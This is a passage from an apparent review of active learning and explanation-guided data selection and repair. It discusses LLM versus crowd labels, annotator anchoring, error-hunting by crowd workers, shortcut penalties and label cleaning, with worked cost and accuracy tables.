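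The survey also covered 33 recent active-learning projects with human annotators. Uncertainty sampling was the most common strategy. The respondents considered 91% of the projects successful, and active learning effective in 67% of them. These figures are opinions, and a team that labels its data only once can't know how well random sampling would have worked. The researchers also personally invited 601 authors of papers on active learning, who may be more favourable to it than most. Respondents complained that it was hard to predict how much money active learning would save.

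Hakimi, Hirlimann and colleagues (2026), in *Do We Still Need Humans in the Loop?*, compared it directly with labels from a large language model. The task was to recognise hostility towards immigrants in German TikTok comments. GPT-5.2 and crowd workers answered the same two questions about each comment, and the researchers used the answers to train small classifiers. These are the results for one of the four classifiers, ModernGBERT, averaged over ten runs:

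| Training labels | Number | Cost of labels | Macro-F1 |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Human, chosen at random | 530 | $44 | 0.677 |
| Human, chosen by entropy | 530 | $44 | 0.703 |
| Human, all available | 3,800 | $316 | 0.726 |
| GPT-5.2, the same comments | 3,800 | $4 | 0.760 |
| GPT-5.2, larger pool | 24,774 | $28 | 0.771 |

Entropy sampling helped here, but labelling everything with GPT-5.2 helped much more and cost less. The pattern was similar for two of the other classifiers. For the fourth, the 3,800 human labels did better than the 24,774 from GPT-5.2 (0.740 compared with 0.718). The human training labels were at a disadvantage because each came from a single crowd worker, and the workers often disagreed, while the test labels came from majority votes.

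None of the four active-learning strategies in the study reliably beat random sampling, whether people or language models provided the labels. Entropy sampling came closest, with a small but fairly consistent lead. Another language model had already filtered the pool to comments about immigration, which may have reduced the benefit of active learning. Hakimi and colleagues warn that the result may not apply to unfiltered pools.

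Language-model labels also have faults. On comments about border control, GPT-5.2 found hostility 49 percentage points more often than the human annotators did. The classifiers trained on its labels were also more confident when they were wrong, making 11% to 30% of their errors with more than 90% confidence, compared with 2% to 14% for classifiers trained on human labels. Uncertainty sampling tends to overlook confident errors, so using language-model labels may make other ways of finding them more valuable. Whether attributions can help find them is still untested.

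Active learning can also choose which texts a language model labels, as in *LLM on a Budget* (2025). This makes most sense when the pool is very large or the language model is expensive.

### What each approach costs

Choosing data takes computation and sometimes a person's time, and the money spent on these could buy more labels instead. If explaining one example takes m predictions, explaining a sample of s examples takes s × m predictions, and explaining a whole pool of N examples takes N × m. Uncertainty sampling takes N predictions, and random sampling takes none.

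Here is an example for a pool of a million reviews. All the prices are assumed, though those for labels are close to what Hakimi and colleagues paid:

- 1,000 predictions cost $0.01, and an explanation takes 500 predictions.
- A practitioner earns $60 an hour and studies one explanation per minute.
- A human label costs $0.10, and a language-model label costs $0.001.

| Method | Predictions | Cost of choosing | Extra human labels for the same money |
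| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Random sampling | 0 | $0 | 0 |
| Explain 200 reviews, then use the formula | 100,000 | $1 | 10 |
| Uncertainty sampling | 1 million | $10 | 100 |
| Explain 200 reviews for a person to study | 100,000 | $201 | 2,010 |
| Explain the whole pool | 500 million | $5,000 | 50,000 |

Suppose the team plans to buy 1,000 human labels. If the formula chooses them, they have to be as useful as 1,010 random labels to justify the extra cost, which is only a very small improvement. If the practitioner studies the explanations herself, her 1,000 labels have to be as useful as 3,010 random ones. That is hard to achieve for overall accuracy, but it may be realistic for a rare fault. If one review in a thousand is sarcastic, 3,010 random labels will include only about three sarcastic reviews, and a good search could find hundreds.

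The table leaves out the compute used for training. Active learning retrains the model after every batch, while a team that samples at random can buy all its labels at once and train once. In Werner and colleagues' experiments, active learning required training between 20 and 60 classifiers. Tuning the explainer, as in the SST-5 test, requires more explanations and training for each setting tried.

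At these prices, a language model could label the entire pool for $1,000, a fifth of the cost of explaining it. It could label 201,000 reviews for the $201 it costs to have a person study 200 explanations.

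## Do people choose and label data better when they see explanations?

Paying a practitioner to study 200 explanations only makes sense if she then chooses better data than she would have without them. Explanations might also help annotators label the data, but that is a separate question, because the same explanation can affect the two jobs differently. For example, if "like" is underlined in a sarcastic review that the model predicted was positive, a practitioner can search for other reviews containing the word, while an annotator may be persuaded that the prediction is correct.

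In Nguyen and Ghose's workflow, only the practitioner sees explanations. Other systems, including Teso and Kersting's CAIPI, show them to the annotator.

### Labelling with the model's reasons on screen

Ghai, Liao and colleagues (2020), in *Explainable Active Learning (XAL)*, tested what explanations do to annotators. They recruited people on Amazon Mechanical Turk, an online marketplace for small tasks, to teach a model to predict whether someone earns more than $80,000 a year. The analysis covers 36 people, 12 in each of three conditions:

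- *Profile only.* The participant reads a person's age, education, occupation and so on, and judges the income.
- *Prediction.* The participant also sees the model's prediction and says whether it is correct.
- *Prediction and explanation.* A bar chart also shows the five features that contributed most to the prediction, along with the model's starting value.

Each participant first labelled 20 practice profiles and saw the right answers. The researchers used the practice scores to measure how well each person knew the task. Each participant then labelled 20 profiles for an early model, which had been trained on two labelled examples and was barely better than guessing, and 20 for a late model, which had received 200 more correct labels. For both models, entropy sampling chose each profile, and the model was retrained after every answer.

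| | Correct labels, early / late | Labels that agreed with the model, early / late | Model accuracy after 20 labels, early / late |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Profile only | 66.7% / 54.2% | 55.0% / 47.9% | 67.0% / 80.4% |
| Prediction | 62.1% / 58.8% | 58.3% / 55.8% | 64.2% / 80.8% |
| Prediction and explanation | 63.3% / 55.0% | 62.9% / 60.0% | 64.0% / 80.3% |

On average, explanations made no clear difference to the labels or to the model. In the late stage, the labels were only slightly more accurate than chance in every condition, because uncertainty sampling was by then selecting profiles that are hard for anyone to judge. Even one of the researchers, who knew the data well, got only 75% of the early profiles right. The 20 late labels changed the model's accuracy by no more than 0.2 points.

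But the averages combine two opposite effects. Compared with seeing only the prediction, seeing the explanation helped people who had done well during practice and hurt people who had done badly. The weaker group accepted more of the model's wrong predictions. Ghai and colleagues call this *anchoring*, meaning that people's judgments move towards an answer they have just seen. They had expected explanations to help the least knowledgeable people most.

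The evidence for anchoring is only suggestive. The p-values were 0.03 for the effect on label accuracy and 0.05 for the effect on wrong agreement. The researchers tested three personal traits against several outcomes, so a few results like these could arise by chance. Splitting 12 people into strong and weak performers also leaves only about six in each group.

### Why anchoring threatens retraining

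If anchoring is real, it harms retraining more than ordinary carelessness does. Suppose a model wrongly labels 100 sarcastic reviews as positive. Annotators who can't see the predictions mislabel 10 of them. Annotators who see each prediction with a plausible explanation accept 30 of the predictions without much thought and judge the other 70 reviews as accurately as the first group, mislabelling 7. That makes 37 wrong labels, all repeating the model's error that the labelling was meant to correct.

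Careless annotators also mislabel some sincere reviews as negative, so their mistakes partly offset each other. Anchored annotators accept the model's correct predictions and some of its wrong ones, so the new labels are biased towards what the model already predicts. If an annotator accepts every prediction, the model is retrained on its own output.

This didn't measurably harm the models in the experiment, but 20 labels may be too few to reveal any harm. The easiest precaution is to hide predictions and explanations from annotators. Nguyen and Ghose's workflow loses nothing by this, because the practitioner has finished with the explanations before labelling starts. For systems that need the annotator's reaction to an explanation, Ghai and colleagues suggest, but didn't test, asking for a judgment before showing the explanation or showing only some of the features.

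### What the annotators noticed

Explanations helped people judge how far training had progressed. When participants saw explanations, their average trust in deploying the model rose from 2.42 out of 5 for the early model to 2.99 for the late one. With profiles alone, it stayed at about 3, although the late model was far more accurate. Explanations could therefore help a team decide when to stop buying labels.

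However, average satisfaction was lower with explanations (about 3.3 out of 5, compared with 4.2 for profiles alone), and participants rated the mental workload higher (about 3.1, compared with 2.2). The drop in satisfaction was significant only for people who said they didn't enjoy thinking hard, and the increase in workload was significant only for those with some knowledge of AI, who may have read the charts more carefully.

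Participants could also comment on the explanations, and did so in 258 of 480 trials. Nearly half the comments were little more than "agree" or "disagree". In 81 of the others, participants asked for a feature to have more or less weight, and in 28 they asked the model to drop a feature, add one or reverse the direction of one. Another 10 were about combinations of features, such as working hours mattering less in farming. People who saw only predictions mostly wrote about occupation, while those who saw explanations commented on a wider range of features, including marital status and gender. One participant was "not sure why females would be rated negatively".

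The study's most encouraging result for choosing data is that the charts drew people's attention to features they might not have thought to question. A practitioner could turn a participant's comment about a feature into a search, for example for high-earning women. Participants also rated explanations of wrong predictions lower than those of correct ones, so low ratings could help identify predictions worth checking. But no participant searched for data, so the experiment can't show whether these reactions lead to a better training set.

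### Explaining why the model wants a label

Before labelling an example, an expert whose labels are expensive may want to know why the model selected it. Phillips, Chang and Friedler (2017), in *Interpretable Active Learning*, explain the selection by adapting LIME to fit its linear formula to the model's certainty instead of the probability of a class. The coefficients then show which features raise or lower that certainty.

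One of their models predicts whether people arrested in Broward County, Florida, will be arrested again. Its prediction for a 34-year-old man with 21 prior offences was fairly certain. According to LIME, having more than 20 prior offences added 0.3 to the certainty, and being male subtracted 0.04.

Phillips and colleagues also group queries that share a source of uncertainty, so that one explanation covers a batch. They tried this on 6,114 chemical reactions, labelled by whether they produced crystals. One batch of 20 combined two similar organic molecules with various inorganic compounds, reaction times and levels of acidity. A chemist can decide from that description whether the experiments are worth doing. The researchers acknowledge that a batch of similar queries may improve the model less than a varied one. Some of the 274 features, such as certain averages of atomic radii, also mean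 little even to chemists.

The groups can reveal whom the model is unsure about. Phillips and colleagues define the *uncertainty bias* of a group as

$$1 - \frac{P(\text{certain} \mid \text{in the group})}{P(\text{certain} \mid \text{outside the group})}$$

where "certain" means at least as certain as the median example. If the model is certain about 30% of a group and 60% of everyone else, the bias is 0.5. In the arrest data, the model was much less certain about Black people than about others, and this was still true after uncertainty sampling had added 2,000 labels. The researchers also tried 150 random starting sets of 400 people. Sets that gave a group a higher bias at the start tended to leave it with a higher bias 1,500 labels later. A team that saw this could stop relying on the query strategy to close the gap and collect a better starting set.

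*Why does this query need to be labeled?* (2025), a study from Sungkyunkwan University in South Korea, goes further and lets labellers change the queries. It splits each pool example's query score into contributions φᵢ from the individual features. The labeller gives each feature a weight wᵢ, and the score becomes

$$\text{adjusted score} = \sum_i w_i\,\phi_i$$

Suppose a factory's model is uncertain about two parts. Part A scores 0.5, with 0.4 from a vibration sensor and 0.1 from temperature. Part B scores 0.3, all from temperature. An engineer would normally label A first because it scores higher. An engineer who knows the vibration sensor is faulty can set its weight to zero, which lowers A's score to 0.1 and puts B first. The study found the method effective on data with noisy features, although the engineer must already know which features to distrust.

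Phillips and colleagues' experiments had no human participants, so they don't show that experts make better choices with these explanations. Explaining a model's uncertainty also won't help with errors it makes confidently, like the sarcastic review.

### Looking for what the model gets wrong

A model's own queries can make it look better than it is. *Toward Machine-Guided, Human-Initiated Explanatory Interactive Learning* (Popordanoska, Kumar and Teso, 2020) shows this with 941 blue points scattered across a plane and 100 red points in 25 small clusters. After about ten labels, the classifier has found a few red clusters and classifies the rest of the plane as blue with high confidence. Uncertainty sampling then keeps selecting points at the edges of the clusters already found and never reaches most of the others. The classifier soon gets these queries right, with sensible explanations,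 so the person labelling them concludes that it works well.

The researchers call this *narrative bias*. It applies to CAIPI, which Teso had co-designed. Nguyen and Ghose's practitioner is less exposed to it because she studies a random sample instead of the model's queries.

The proposed remedy is *explanatory guided learning*, in which the person chooses the examples. Popordanoska, Kumar and Teso (2020), in *Machine Guides, Human Supervises*, implement it like this:

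1. Train the classifier.
2. Fit a simple decision tree that imitates it, and turn the tree into rules, usually between 5 and 30.
3. Show the rules to a person, who looks for one that is wrong and supplies an example that contradicts it.
4. Add the example to the training data and start again.

One rule for a hepatitis dataset predicts death for patients aged 39 to 48 whose alkaline phosphatase, a blood measurement, is above 73. A doctor can quickly judge whether that is plausible. For the restaurant reviews, a rule might be "if the text contains *like*, predict positive". The practitioner could think of sarcasm as soon as she read it, even if her sample contained no sarcastic reviews.

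How much people can improve a classifier by looking at rules that summarise it depends largely on how accurate the rules are. Popordanoska and colleagues prove that an ideal teacher who sees only such rules can reduce the classifier's error to at most 2ρ, where ρ is the largest error the rules can make in describing a classifier. If the rules can be wrong on up to 10% of inputs, the final classifier could still be wrong on up to 20%.

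The researchers measured narrative bias as the classifier's F1 score on the queries minus its F1 score on test data, so a positive number means that the queries flatter it. These are averages over 100 queries on the red and blue points:

| | F1 on test data | Narrative bias |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Uncertainty sampling | 0.52 | 0.34 |
| Person picks equal numbers of each class, without explanations | 0.47 | 0.06 |
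| Person picks with the help of rules | 0.70 | −0.69 |

The "person" in this experiment is a program that knows all the true labels. It usually picks the worst rule and then returns an example that the classifier gets wrong, if there is one. If the classifier is wrong about every query, its F1 on the queries is zero and the narrative bias is the negative of its test score, which explains the strange −0.69. A real person who saw only mistakes would underestimate the classifier.

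The results on other data are disappointing, given how much information the program has. Across 16 datasets, including the red and blue points, the method came first or tied for first on nine. The researchers then planted confident errors in 15 of the datasets, which should have favoured the method, but it came first or tied for first on only seven.

They also simulated less attentive people, who picked the worst rule 50% to 80% of the time instead of about 90%, and the results mostly held up. But these simulated people never mistook a correct prediction for an error, or a wrong rule for a right one. The simulation therefore leaves out anchoring, the human weakness that matters most here, which would make people mistake wrong rules for right ones.

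### Paying people to beat a classifier

People can find a classifier's confident errors without explanations. *Beat the Machine* (Attenberg, Ipeirotis and Provost, 2011) studied classifiers that keep advertisements off offensive web pages. Less than 0.1% of pages contain hate speech. If a classifier misses 5% of those, someone would have to check about 20,000 random pages to find one miss, which would cost $2,000 at ten cents a label.

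The researchers instead paid Mechanical Turk workers up to 50 cents for each page that fooled the classifier. It took them several attempts to get the incentives right:

- At first, workers had to wait for human judges to check each page, so they couldn't tell whether they were doing well. The researchers added an instant display of the classifier's answer.
- Workers then sent in harmless pages that the classifier had flagged, because these were easier to find than hate speech it had missed. The researchers made the two kinds of error into separate tasks.
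- Finally, they tied the bonus to the classifier's confidence, so that the most confident mistakes paid best.

For comparison, other people checked pages sampled at random but spread evenly over the range of the classifier's scores. This method already finds more errors than plain random sampling.

| | Errors among pages from the random sample | Errors among pages that workers submitted |
| --- | --- | --- |
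| Hate speech | 9% | 27% |
| Adult content | 16% | More than 25% |

These percentages don't compare the effort involved. Workers could see the classifier's answer and drop a page before submitting it, and the 27% leaves out those pages. The kind of error is more informative. A quarter of the workers' errors were offensive pages that the classifier had called harmless with 100% confidence, while in most of the random sample's errors the classifier was only narrowly wrong.

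A new classifier trained on some of the errors that workers found could correctly classify others, which suggests that the errors came from whole areas the original classifier had missed and weren't just oddities. But the new classifier did poorly on the errors from the random sample, and a classifier trained on those did poorly on the workers' finds, so a team would need both kinds of data. Attenberg and colleagues didn't retrain the original classifier on what the workers found, and they warn that adding many extreme mistakes can damage some models.

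People have searched for image classifiers' errors in a similar way. *Adversarial Test Set for Image Classification* describes a public contest in 2020 that rewarded participants for finding photos that leading classifiers got wrong.

Later work added explanations to the search. *A Hybrid Approach to Identifying Unknown Unknowns of Predictive Models* (Vandenhof, 2019) learns simple rules that approximate the model's confident predictions, then challenges crowd workers to contradict them. *Contradict the Machine* (Vandenhof and Law, 2019) combines crowd workers with a multi-armed bandit, an algorithm that tries several options and gradually favours those that work best. This resembles explanatory guided learning, but with real people instead of a simulated supervisor.

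Rules should make the search easier, because they show a worker how the model classifies examples before she starts. They could also narrow it, since she may not look for faults that aren't apparent from the rules. An experiment could test this by giving two groups the same classifier, pay and instant feedback, and showing the rules to only one group. *Beat the Machine* has no such second group, so it can't show whether explanations help. It does show that their benefit has to be measured against what workers can already do with a cash bonus and a search engine.

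### Can a formula stand in for the person?

Because experiments with people are slow and expensive, much of this research simulates them. *Use-Case-Grounded Simulations for Explanation Evaluation* tests how well such simulations work. For each kind of explanation, the researchers train an algorithm to answer the same questions as the participants in a user study, using the same information. If the algorithm can't learn to answer from SHAP scores, for instance, the scores probably don't contain the information a person would need.

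One task asks whether a model's output would rise if a certain feature rose. Another asks whether the training data contains the missing-age fault from Kaur and colleagues' study. Each human result comes from 20 Mechanical Turk workers, who practised on 15 questions first:

| | Effect of raising a feature: algorithm | People | Missing-age fault: algorithm | People |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
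| LIME | 99.7% | 69.4% | 75.9% | 48.0% |
| SHAP | 64.9% | 41.4% | 100% | 67.4% |
| No explanation | 60.3% | 48.6% | 67.3% | 40.7% |

The algorithm correctly predicted that LIME would be better for one task and SHAP for the other. In a third task, which was to guess the model's prediction, LIME worked best for both the algorithm and the people in an earlier study.

However, the algorithm is a poor guide to how *well* people will do. Extra practice isn't the main reason, because the algorithm still reached 94.5% with LIME on the first task when it had only 16 training examples, about as many as the workers had. Some groups of workers scored below the 50% expected from random guessing, so they were probably applying a wrong idea fairly consistently. An algorithm that learns from the right answers is unlikely to develop such an idea. The researchers therefore recommend using simulations to decide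 which explanations to test on people, but not to replace those tests.

Nguyen and Ghose's formula is a bolder kind of simulation. It doesn't learn from anyone's answers, and it assumes in advance that a practitioner notices conflicting pairs and searches by dot product. A study to validate it could give several practitioners the same classifier, the same 200 explained predictions and a search tool for the pool, and ask each to choose 200 examples for labelling. It would need to measure four things:

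- *Noticing.* Do the inputs that practitioners mark as surprising have high conflict scores? A practitioner might, for example, mark the sincere and the sarcastic review, a pair that the formula ignores.
- *Searching.* Starting from the same surprising inputs, do the practitioner and the formula find the same kind of example? Counting shared examples isn't enough, because two people looking for sarcasm could pick entirely different sarcastic reviews. Judges who don't know who chose each batch could count how many examples show the fault. (Two random batches of 200 from a pool of 10,000 share four examples on average, so a small overlap means nothing.)
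- *Agreement between practitioners.* If two practitioners choose very different data, there is no single human choice for the formula to imitate.
- *The retrained model.* Does each batch improve the classifier equally, both overall and on the faulty cases?

The study should also include practitioners who see the same 200 predictions without explanations. If they choose equally good data, the formula might not be worth using, even if it matches the practitioners who have explanations.

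## When is labelling more data the right repair for a fault?

A practitioner who has found a fault doesn't always need new labels to fix it. If a newsgroup classifier relies on the word "Posting", she can delete the word from every post and retrain. If a review classifier misreads sarcasm because it treats "like" as praise, deleting "like" would also make it worse at recognising sincere praise, so new examples are probably the better choice. She has five main options:

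- label new examples
- correct wrong labels in the data she already has
- delete or alter features
- correct the model's explanation and train on the correction
- change the *training loss*, the quantity that training tries to minimise, so that it penalises the model for relying on the wrong features

Lertvittayakumjorn and Toni reviewed 15 studies that use explanations to repair text models. They divide the work into three steps: show explanations to people, collect their feedback, and use it to update the model. The studies split up like this:

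| | Number of studies |
| --- | --- |
| **Feedback** | |
| Labels | 6 |
| Words, or scores for words | 7 |
| Something else, such as rules | 5 |
| **Update** | |
| Change the training data | 11 |
| Adjust the model's parameters directly | 4 |
| Change the training process | 4 |

(Three studies collected both labels and words, and four updated the model in two ways.)

These 15 studies mostly altered the training data they already had, by correcting labels, removing words or adding altered copies of existing examples. None tested the practitioner's workflow, in which a person uses an explanation to decide which new examples annotators should label. Lertvittayakumjorn and Toni mention new training examples only as a kind of feedback that future research could explore.

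Two of the studies come close to using explanations to choose data for people to label. Teso and Kersting's CAIPI uses an ordinary query strategy to pick examples from an unlabelled pool before anyone sees an explanation. In *Refining Language Models with Compositional Explanations* (Yao et al., 2021), people explained in a structured way why the model had failed. The system used their explanations to give rough labels to unlabelled texts, so annotators didn't label those texts one by one.

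Only two of the 15 studies compared the human effort with that of ordinary labelling. In one, 77 people each had 30 minutes to improve a classifier that separates messages about hockey from those about baseball. The classifier started with ten labelled messages. One group could only label more messages, and labelled 182 on average. The other group, which saw explanations and could also add, remove or reweight words, labelled 47. When the classifiers used a short list of words, which the second group could edit, that group's classifiers did better (an F1 score of 0.85, compared with 0.77). But when the researchers used every word in the labelled messages, the first group's classifiers did better (0.94, compared with 0.87).

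So plain labelling can be the better choice when labels are quick to produce and the pool has plenty of useful examples. This test had no planted shortcut, though, and a shortcut changes how the options compare.

### Counting counterexamples

Suppose 1,000 of the 10,000 X-rays in a pool carry a hospital's tag, and 950 of those show pneumonia. The other 50 are *counterexamples*, which carry the shortcut (the tag) but have a different label. A model that treats the tag as a sign of pneumonia needs some of these in its training data. Untagged X-rays with pneumonia also help, because the model must learn other signs of the disease to classify them correctly, but they don't show that a tagged X-ray can be free of pneumonia.

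The team can afford 200 labels:

| How the team picks 200 X-rays | Expected counterexamples |
| --- | --- |
| At random from the whole pool | 1 |
| At random from the tagged X-rays | 10 |
| By any rule, if the pool has no counterexamples | 0 |

About 36% of random samples from the whole pool would contain no counterexamples. If *m* of the *N* items in the pool carry the shortcut, searching among those items finds *N*/*m* times as many counterexamples as random sampling. That is ten times as many here, but it would be only twice as many if half the X-rays had tags.

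Knowing more about the data can narrow the search further. Suppose 100 of the tagged X-rays come from routine check-ups, and 40 of those are healthy. Labelling just these 100 would give the team 40 counterexamples. An attribution may have led the team to suspect the tag, but finding these X-rays depends on recognising tags and knowing how the hospital works.

However, finding more counterexamples may not be enough, because the same search also brings in 190 tagged X-rays that do show pneumonia. If the original training set has 1,000 X-rays with the same proportions as the pool, the new labels change it like this:

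| Added to the training set | Tagged X-rays | Counterexamples | Share of tagged X-rays |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Nothing | 100 | 5 | 5% |
| 200 random X-rays | 120 | 6 | 5% |
| 200 tagged X-rays | 300 | 15 | 5% |
| Only the 10 counterexamples among those 200 | 110 | 15 | 14% |

After the team adds all 200 tagged X-rays, the tag still predicts pneumonia 95% of the time. The model has more exceptions to learn from, but the tag is no less useful for prediction. The team should therefore give the counterexamples extra weight in training, or leave out most of the X-rays that confirm the shortcut. Even 14% counterexamples may be too few. In Clark and colleagues' experiment, 20% of the watermarked photos in the confounded data showed a cat instead of a dog, and the networks still learned to use the watermark.

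If the pool has no counterexamples, no query strategy can find any, whether it selects by attribution, by uncertainty or at random. The practitioner won't know in advance whether the pool has any, but she can estimate how common they are by labelling a random sample. If she labels 200 randomly chosen tagged X-rays and finds no counterexample, she can be 95% confident that fewer than about 1.5% of the tagged X-rays are counterexamples. She should then probably look for data elsewhere, such as X-rays of healthy patients from the hospital that uses the tag, or try a different repair.

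### Deleting misleading words

Labelling can be slow, as with the newsgroup classifier. Almost all the posts that contain "Posting" are about atheism, so the practitioner could expect only about two counterexamples in 1,000 new posts from the same source.

Ribeiro and colleagues asked crowd workers to delete such words instead. The workers knew something about religion but weren't machine-learning experts. The experiment had three rounds:

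1. Ten workers each saw ten posts, with LIME's ten most important words for each, and marked the words that the classifier shouldn't use. The researchers trained a new classifier for each worker without those words.
2. Five new workers did the same for each of the ten classifiers, which produced 50 more.
3. Five more workers did the same for each of the 50, which produced 250.

The original classifier had done badly on web pages from outside the newsgroups. Average accuracy on those pages rose with each round, although the workers never saw them. Each round took a worker 3.6 minutes on average, so three rounds took just under 11 minutes per final classifier.

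Workers deleted 200 words on average over the three rounds when submodular pick chose the posts to explain, compared with 157 when the posts were random, and the resulting classifiers were more accurate. The workers also largely agreed on which words to delete. Of those 200 words, 174 were chosen by at least half the workers and 68 by all of them.

This is good evidence that people can use attributions to repair a model quickly. It doesn't show that they needed attributions, because no group of workers got a plain list of common words to clean up. The faults were also unusually easy to fix. Lertvittayakumjorn and Toni report that five of the 15 studies in their survey used this newsgroup collection, and they repeat a criticism that simple text processing, such as stripping out punctuation and names, could remove many such faults.

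Deleting a feature only works if it is never a valid reason for the prediction. A person can see that "Posting" has nothing to do with atheism, but "like" often expresses praise. Lertvittayakumjorn and Toni point out that it is easier to confirm or remove what a model has learned than to give it new knowledge. Recognising sarcasm requires new knowledge, so labelling more data is a better repair for that fault.

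### Correcting the explanation

CAIPI lets the user correct an explanation without deleting a feature from the whole dataset. When a prediction is right but its explanation is wrong, the user marks the features that shouldn't have mattered. For each marked feature, CAIPI adds several copies of the example to the training data, changing that feature in each copy but keeping the label. With five copies per feature and three marked features, one correction produces 15 new examples.

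These copies can replace the counterexamples that a pool lacks. Teso and Kersting tested this on small images, each a grid of five by five coloured pixels, with two possible rules:

- *Corner rule:* the image is positive if all four corners have the same colour.
- *Top-row rule:* the image is positive if the three middle pixels of the top row all have different colours.

Both rules give the same answer for every image in the dataset. Each label therefore fits both rules, and any number of extra labels from the same source wouldn't show which rule the user has in mind.

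The researchers simulated one user who wanted the corner rule and another who wanted the top-row rule. They trained an L1 support vector machine, a linear classifier whose training pushes most of its weights to zero. Without corrections, it leaned towards the top-row rule, which needs fewer features. Corrections favouring the corner rule moved it clearly towards that rule, and corrections favouring the top-row rule helped it learn that rule faster. But corrections had little effect on an L2 support vector machine, which tends to spread its weight over many features. Corrections and labels can help only if the model can learn the right rule.

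The second test used Fashion-MNIST, a collection of clothing images. The researchers added a small grey patch to a corner of every image. The patch's shade indicated the class in the training data but was random in the test data. Without corrections, a neural network classified 48% of the test images correctly. Adding one altered copy of every training image raised this to 82%, and adding three or five copies of each raised it to 85%.

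The gain is large, but the corrections were perfect and covered every training image. Anyone who knows that the corner patches are misleading could write a script to randomise them all without looking at any explanations. CAIPI would be more useful for a shortcut that varies between examples, but the user would have to spot it in each one. If the user marks a relevant feature as irrelevant by mistake, the copies will have the wrong labels. Teso and Kersting suggest giving the copies less weight when corrections may be unreliable.

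### Penalising the wrong features

The training loss offers a way to use corrections without making copies. For each example, someone supplies a mask that marks the irrelevant features. (This is the opposite of the medical masks used to select images, which mark what *does* matter.) The best-known version, called "right for the right reasons", minimises

$$\ell\big(f(x),y\big) \;+\; \lambda\,\big\|m\odot\nabla_x f(x)\big\|^2 \;+\; \beta\,\|\theta\|^2$$

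The first term is the ordinary prediction error. In the second, m is the mask and ∇f is the gradient, so the term is large if a small change to an irrelevant feature would change the output. The third, *weight decay*, keeps the model's weights θ small. The settings λ and β control how much the last two terms matter. Younesian and colleagues' penalty for graphs works similarly.

Schramowski, Stammer and colleagues (2020), in *Making deep neural networks right for the right scientific reasons*, applied such a penalty to the source tags on horse photos that Lapuschkin and colleagues had made famous. The heatmaps then stopped highlighting the tag, and test accuracy fell from 78% to 73%. The heatmaps are weak evidence that the network ignored the tag, because the penalty acts on the same gradients that produce a Grad-CAM heatmap. The drop in accuracy is what one would expect if the network had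 stopped using the tag, since the tag was still a useful clue on the test photos.

Their main experiment is more convincing because it changed the test images. A network sorted images of sugar beet leaves into healthy and diseased, with an accuracy of 99%, but its heatmaps highlighted the gel on which the leaves lay. The researchers penalised it for using the gel. They then tested both versions on the original images and on images in which they had replaced the background with an average colour:

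| Accuracy | Without penalty | With penalty |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Original images | 99% | 95% |
| Background replaced by the average of the background areas | 81% | 87% |
| Background replaced by the average of the whole image | 50% | 82% |

With two classes, 50% is no better than guessing. A team that looked only at the original test images would have rejected the repair, since it lowered accuracy on them by four points. Testing any repair for a shortcut, including new labels, requires a test set in which the shortcut doesn't work.

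### When the penalty measures the wrong thing

The penalty depends on the gradient at each training example, which can be misleading. For example, the output of Model C, from the discussion of the impossibility theorems, is flat between −0.2 and 0.2 and then falls steeply. At 0 its gradient is zero, so the penalty is zero, although the model relies heavily on the feature further from 0.

Ghitu, Wicker and Piratla (2025), in *Model Guidance via Robust Feature Attribution*, replace the second term with the largest gradient anywhere near the example:

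$$\lambda\max_{\|\xi\|\le\varepsilon}\big\|m\odot\nabla_x f(x+m\odot\xi)\big\|$$

Here ξ is a change to the irrelevant features, of size at most ε. For Model C, an ε of 0.5 reaches the steep part, where the slope is about 3.1, so the penalty is no longer zero. Finding the exact maximum is intractable for a large network, so the researchers tried three approximations: sampling random changes, searching step by step for a bad change, and calculating an upper limit on the gradient.

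They grouped the test data by features such as class or the presence of a shortcut and measured accuracy on the worst group. These are the results in percent:

| | Ordinary training | Original penalty | Best earlier method | Best new version |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Digits with a planted patch | 22.4 | 85.4 | 88.1 | 94.7 |
| Skin images with a planted patch | 48.4 | 68.3 | 70.8 | 78.1 |
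| Movie reviews with a planted word | 0.1 | 64.7 | 68.6 | 83.0 |
| Skin-cancer photos | 51.7 | 63.0 | 70.9 | 78.2 |
| Plant images | 52.5 | 64.8 | 76.0 | 82.3 |

The training set of movie reviews also had no counterexamples. The researchers put "spielberg" at the start of every positive training review and "jonah" at the start of every negative one, then placed the two words at random in the test reviews. More training reviews of the same kind would only have strengthened the shortcut.

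Ghitu and colleagues report that their method consistently reduces test-time errors by 20% compared with the best earlier methods. The 20% is relative to the earlier methods' error rate, and it is only approximate. On the plant images, average accuracy rose from 76.5% to 82.7%, which is 27% fewer errors. On the skin-cancer photos, it rose from 86.2% to 87.3%, which is 8% fewer. These comparisons use the best of the three new versions for each dataset. On the movie reviews, the worst-group results varied widely between runs, with a standard deviation of 12 points for the new method and 25 for the best earlier one.

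Masks for 20% of the training data were enough for the method to suppress a shortcut effectively. The quality of the masks mattered more than their number. The most harmful mistake was making them too large, which penalises the model for using valid features, while masks that were too small did little damage.

Masks may also get credit for improvements that come from weight decay. When Ghitu and colleagues removed masks but left weight decay unchanged, the methods that used weight decay kept almost the same worst-group accuracy. They suspect that weight decay may be what protects many earlier methods from shortcuts, or at least that those methods need it. The version of their own method that did best on most datasets doesn't use weight decay.

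Finally, a penalty covers only the features someone has marked. If a model has several shortcuts, suppressing one can make it rely more on the others, as Ghitu and colleagues acknowledge. Some shortcuts, such as a blurred background, also have no distinct location, so a mask can't separate them from the valid evidence.

### Correcting old labels

If the training data contains wrong labels, adding correct ones is an indirect repair, because the new labels have to outweigh the old. Heatmaps are little help in finding the wrong ones, as the planted-fault tests showed. Teso, Giunchiglia and colleagues (2021), in *Interactive Label Cleaning with Example-based Explanations*, use training examples as explanations instead. Their method, CINCER, checks labelled examples as they arrive:

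1. Compare the model's prediction with the label that came with the example. The *suspicion* is the probability of the predicted class minus the probability of the given label. If it is below 0.2, accept the label.
2. Otherwise, find the training example that most supports the model's prediction. This is the one whose removal would do most to make the given label seem likelier. An approximation called an influence function estimates this without retraining the model.
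3. Show both examples to an annotator, who can correct either label or both.

Suppose a sarcastic review arrives with the correct label, "negative", and the model gives it a 97% chance of being positive. The suspicion is 0.97 − 0.03 = 0.94. CINCER might then show the annotator an older sarcastic review that someone had wrongly labelled as positive. Correcting that label would remove part of the fault's cause.

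The researchers randomly changed 20% of the training labels in five datasets. CINCER corrected between 33% and 80% more labels than the alternatives, one of which asked only about the incoming examples. It found about 75% of the wrong labels, compared with 50% for the other methods, and the resulting classifiers had higher F1 scores. About 95% of its questions involved at least one wrong label.

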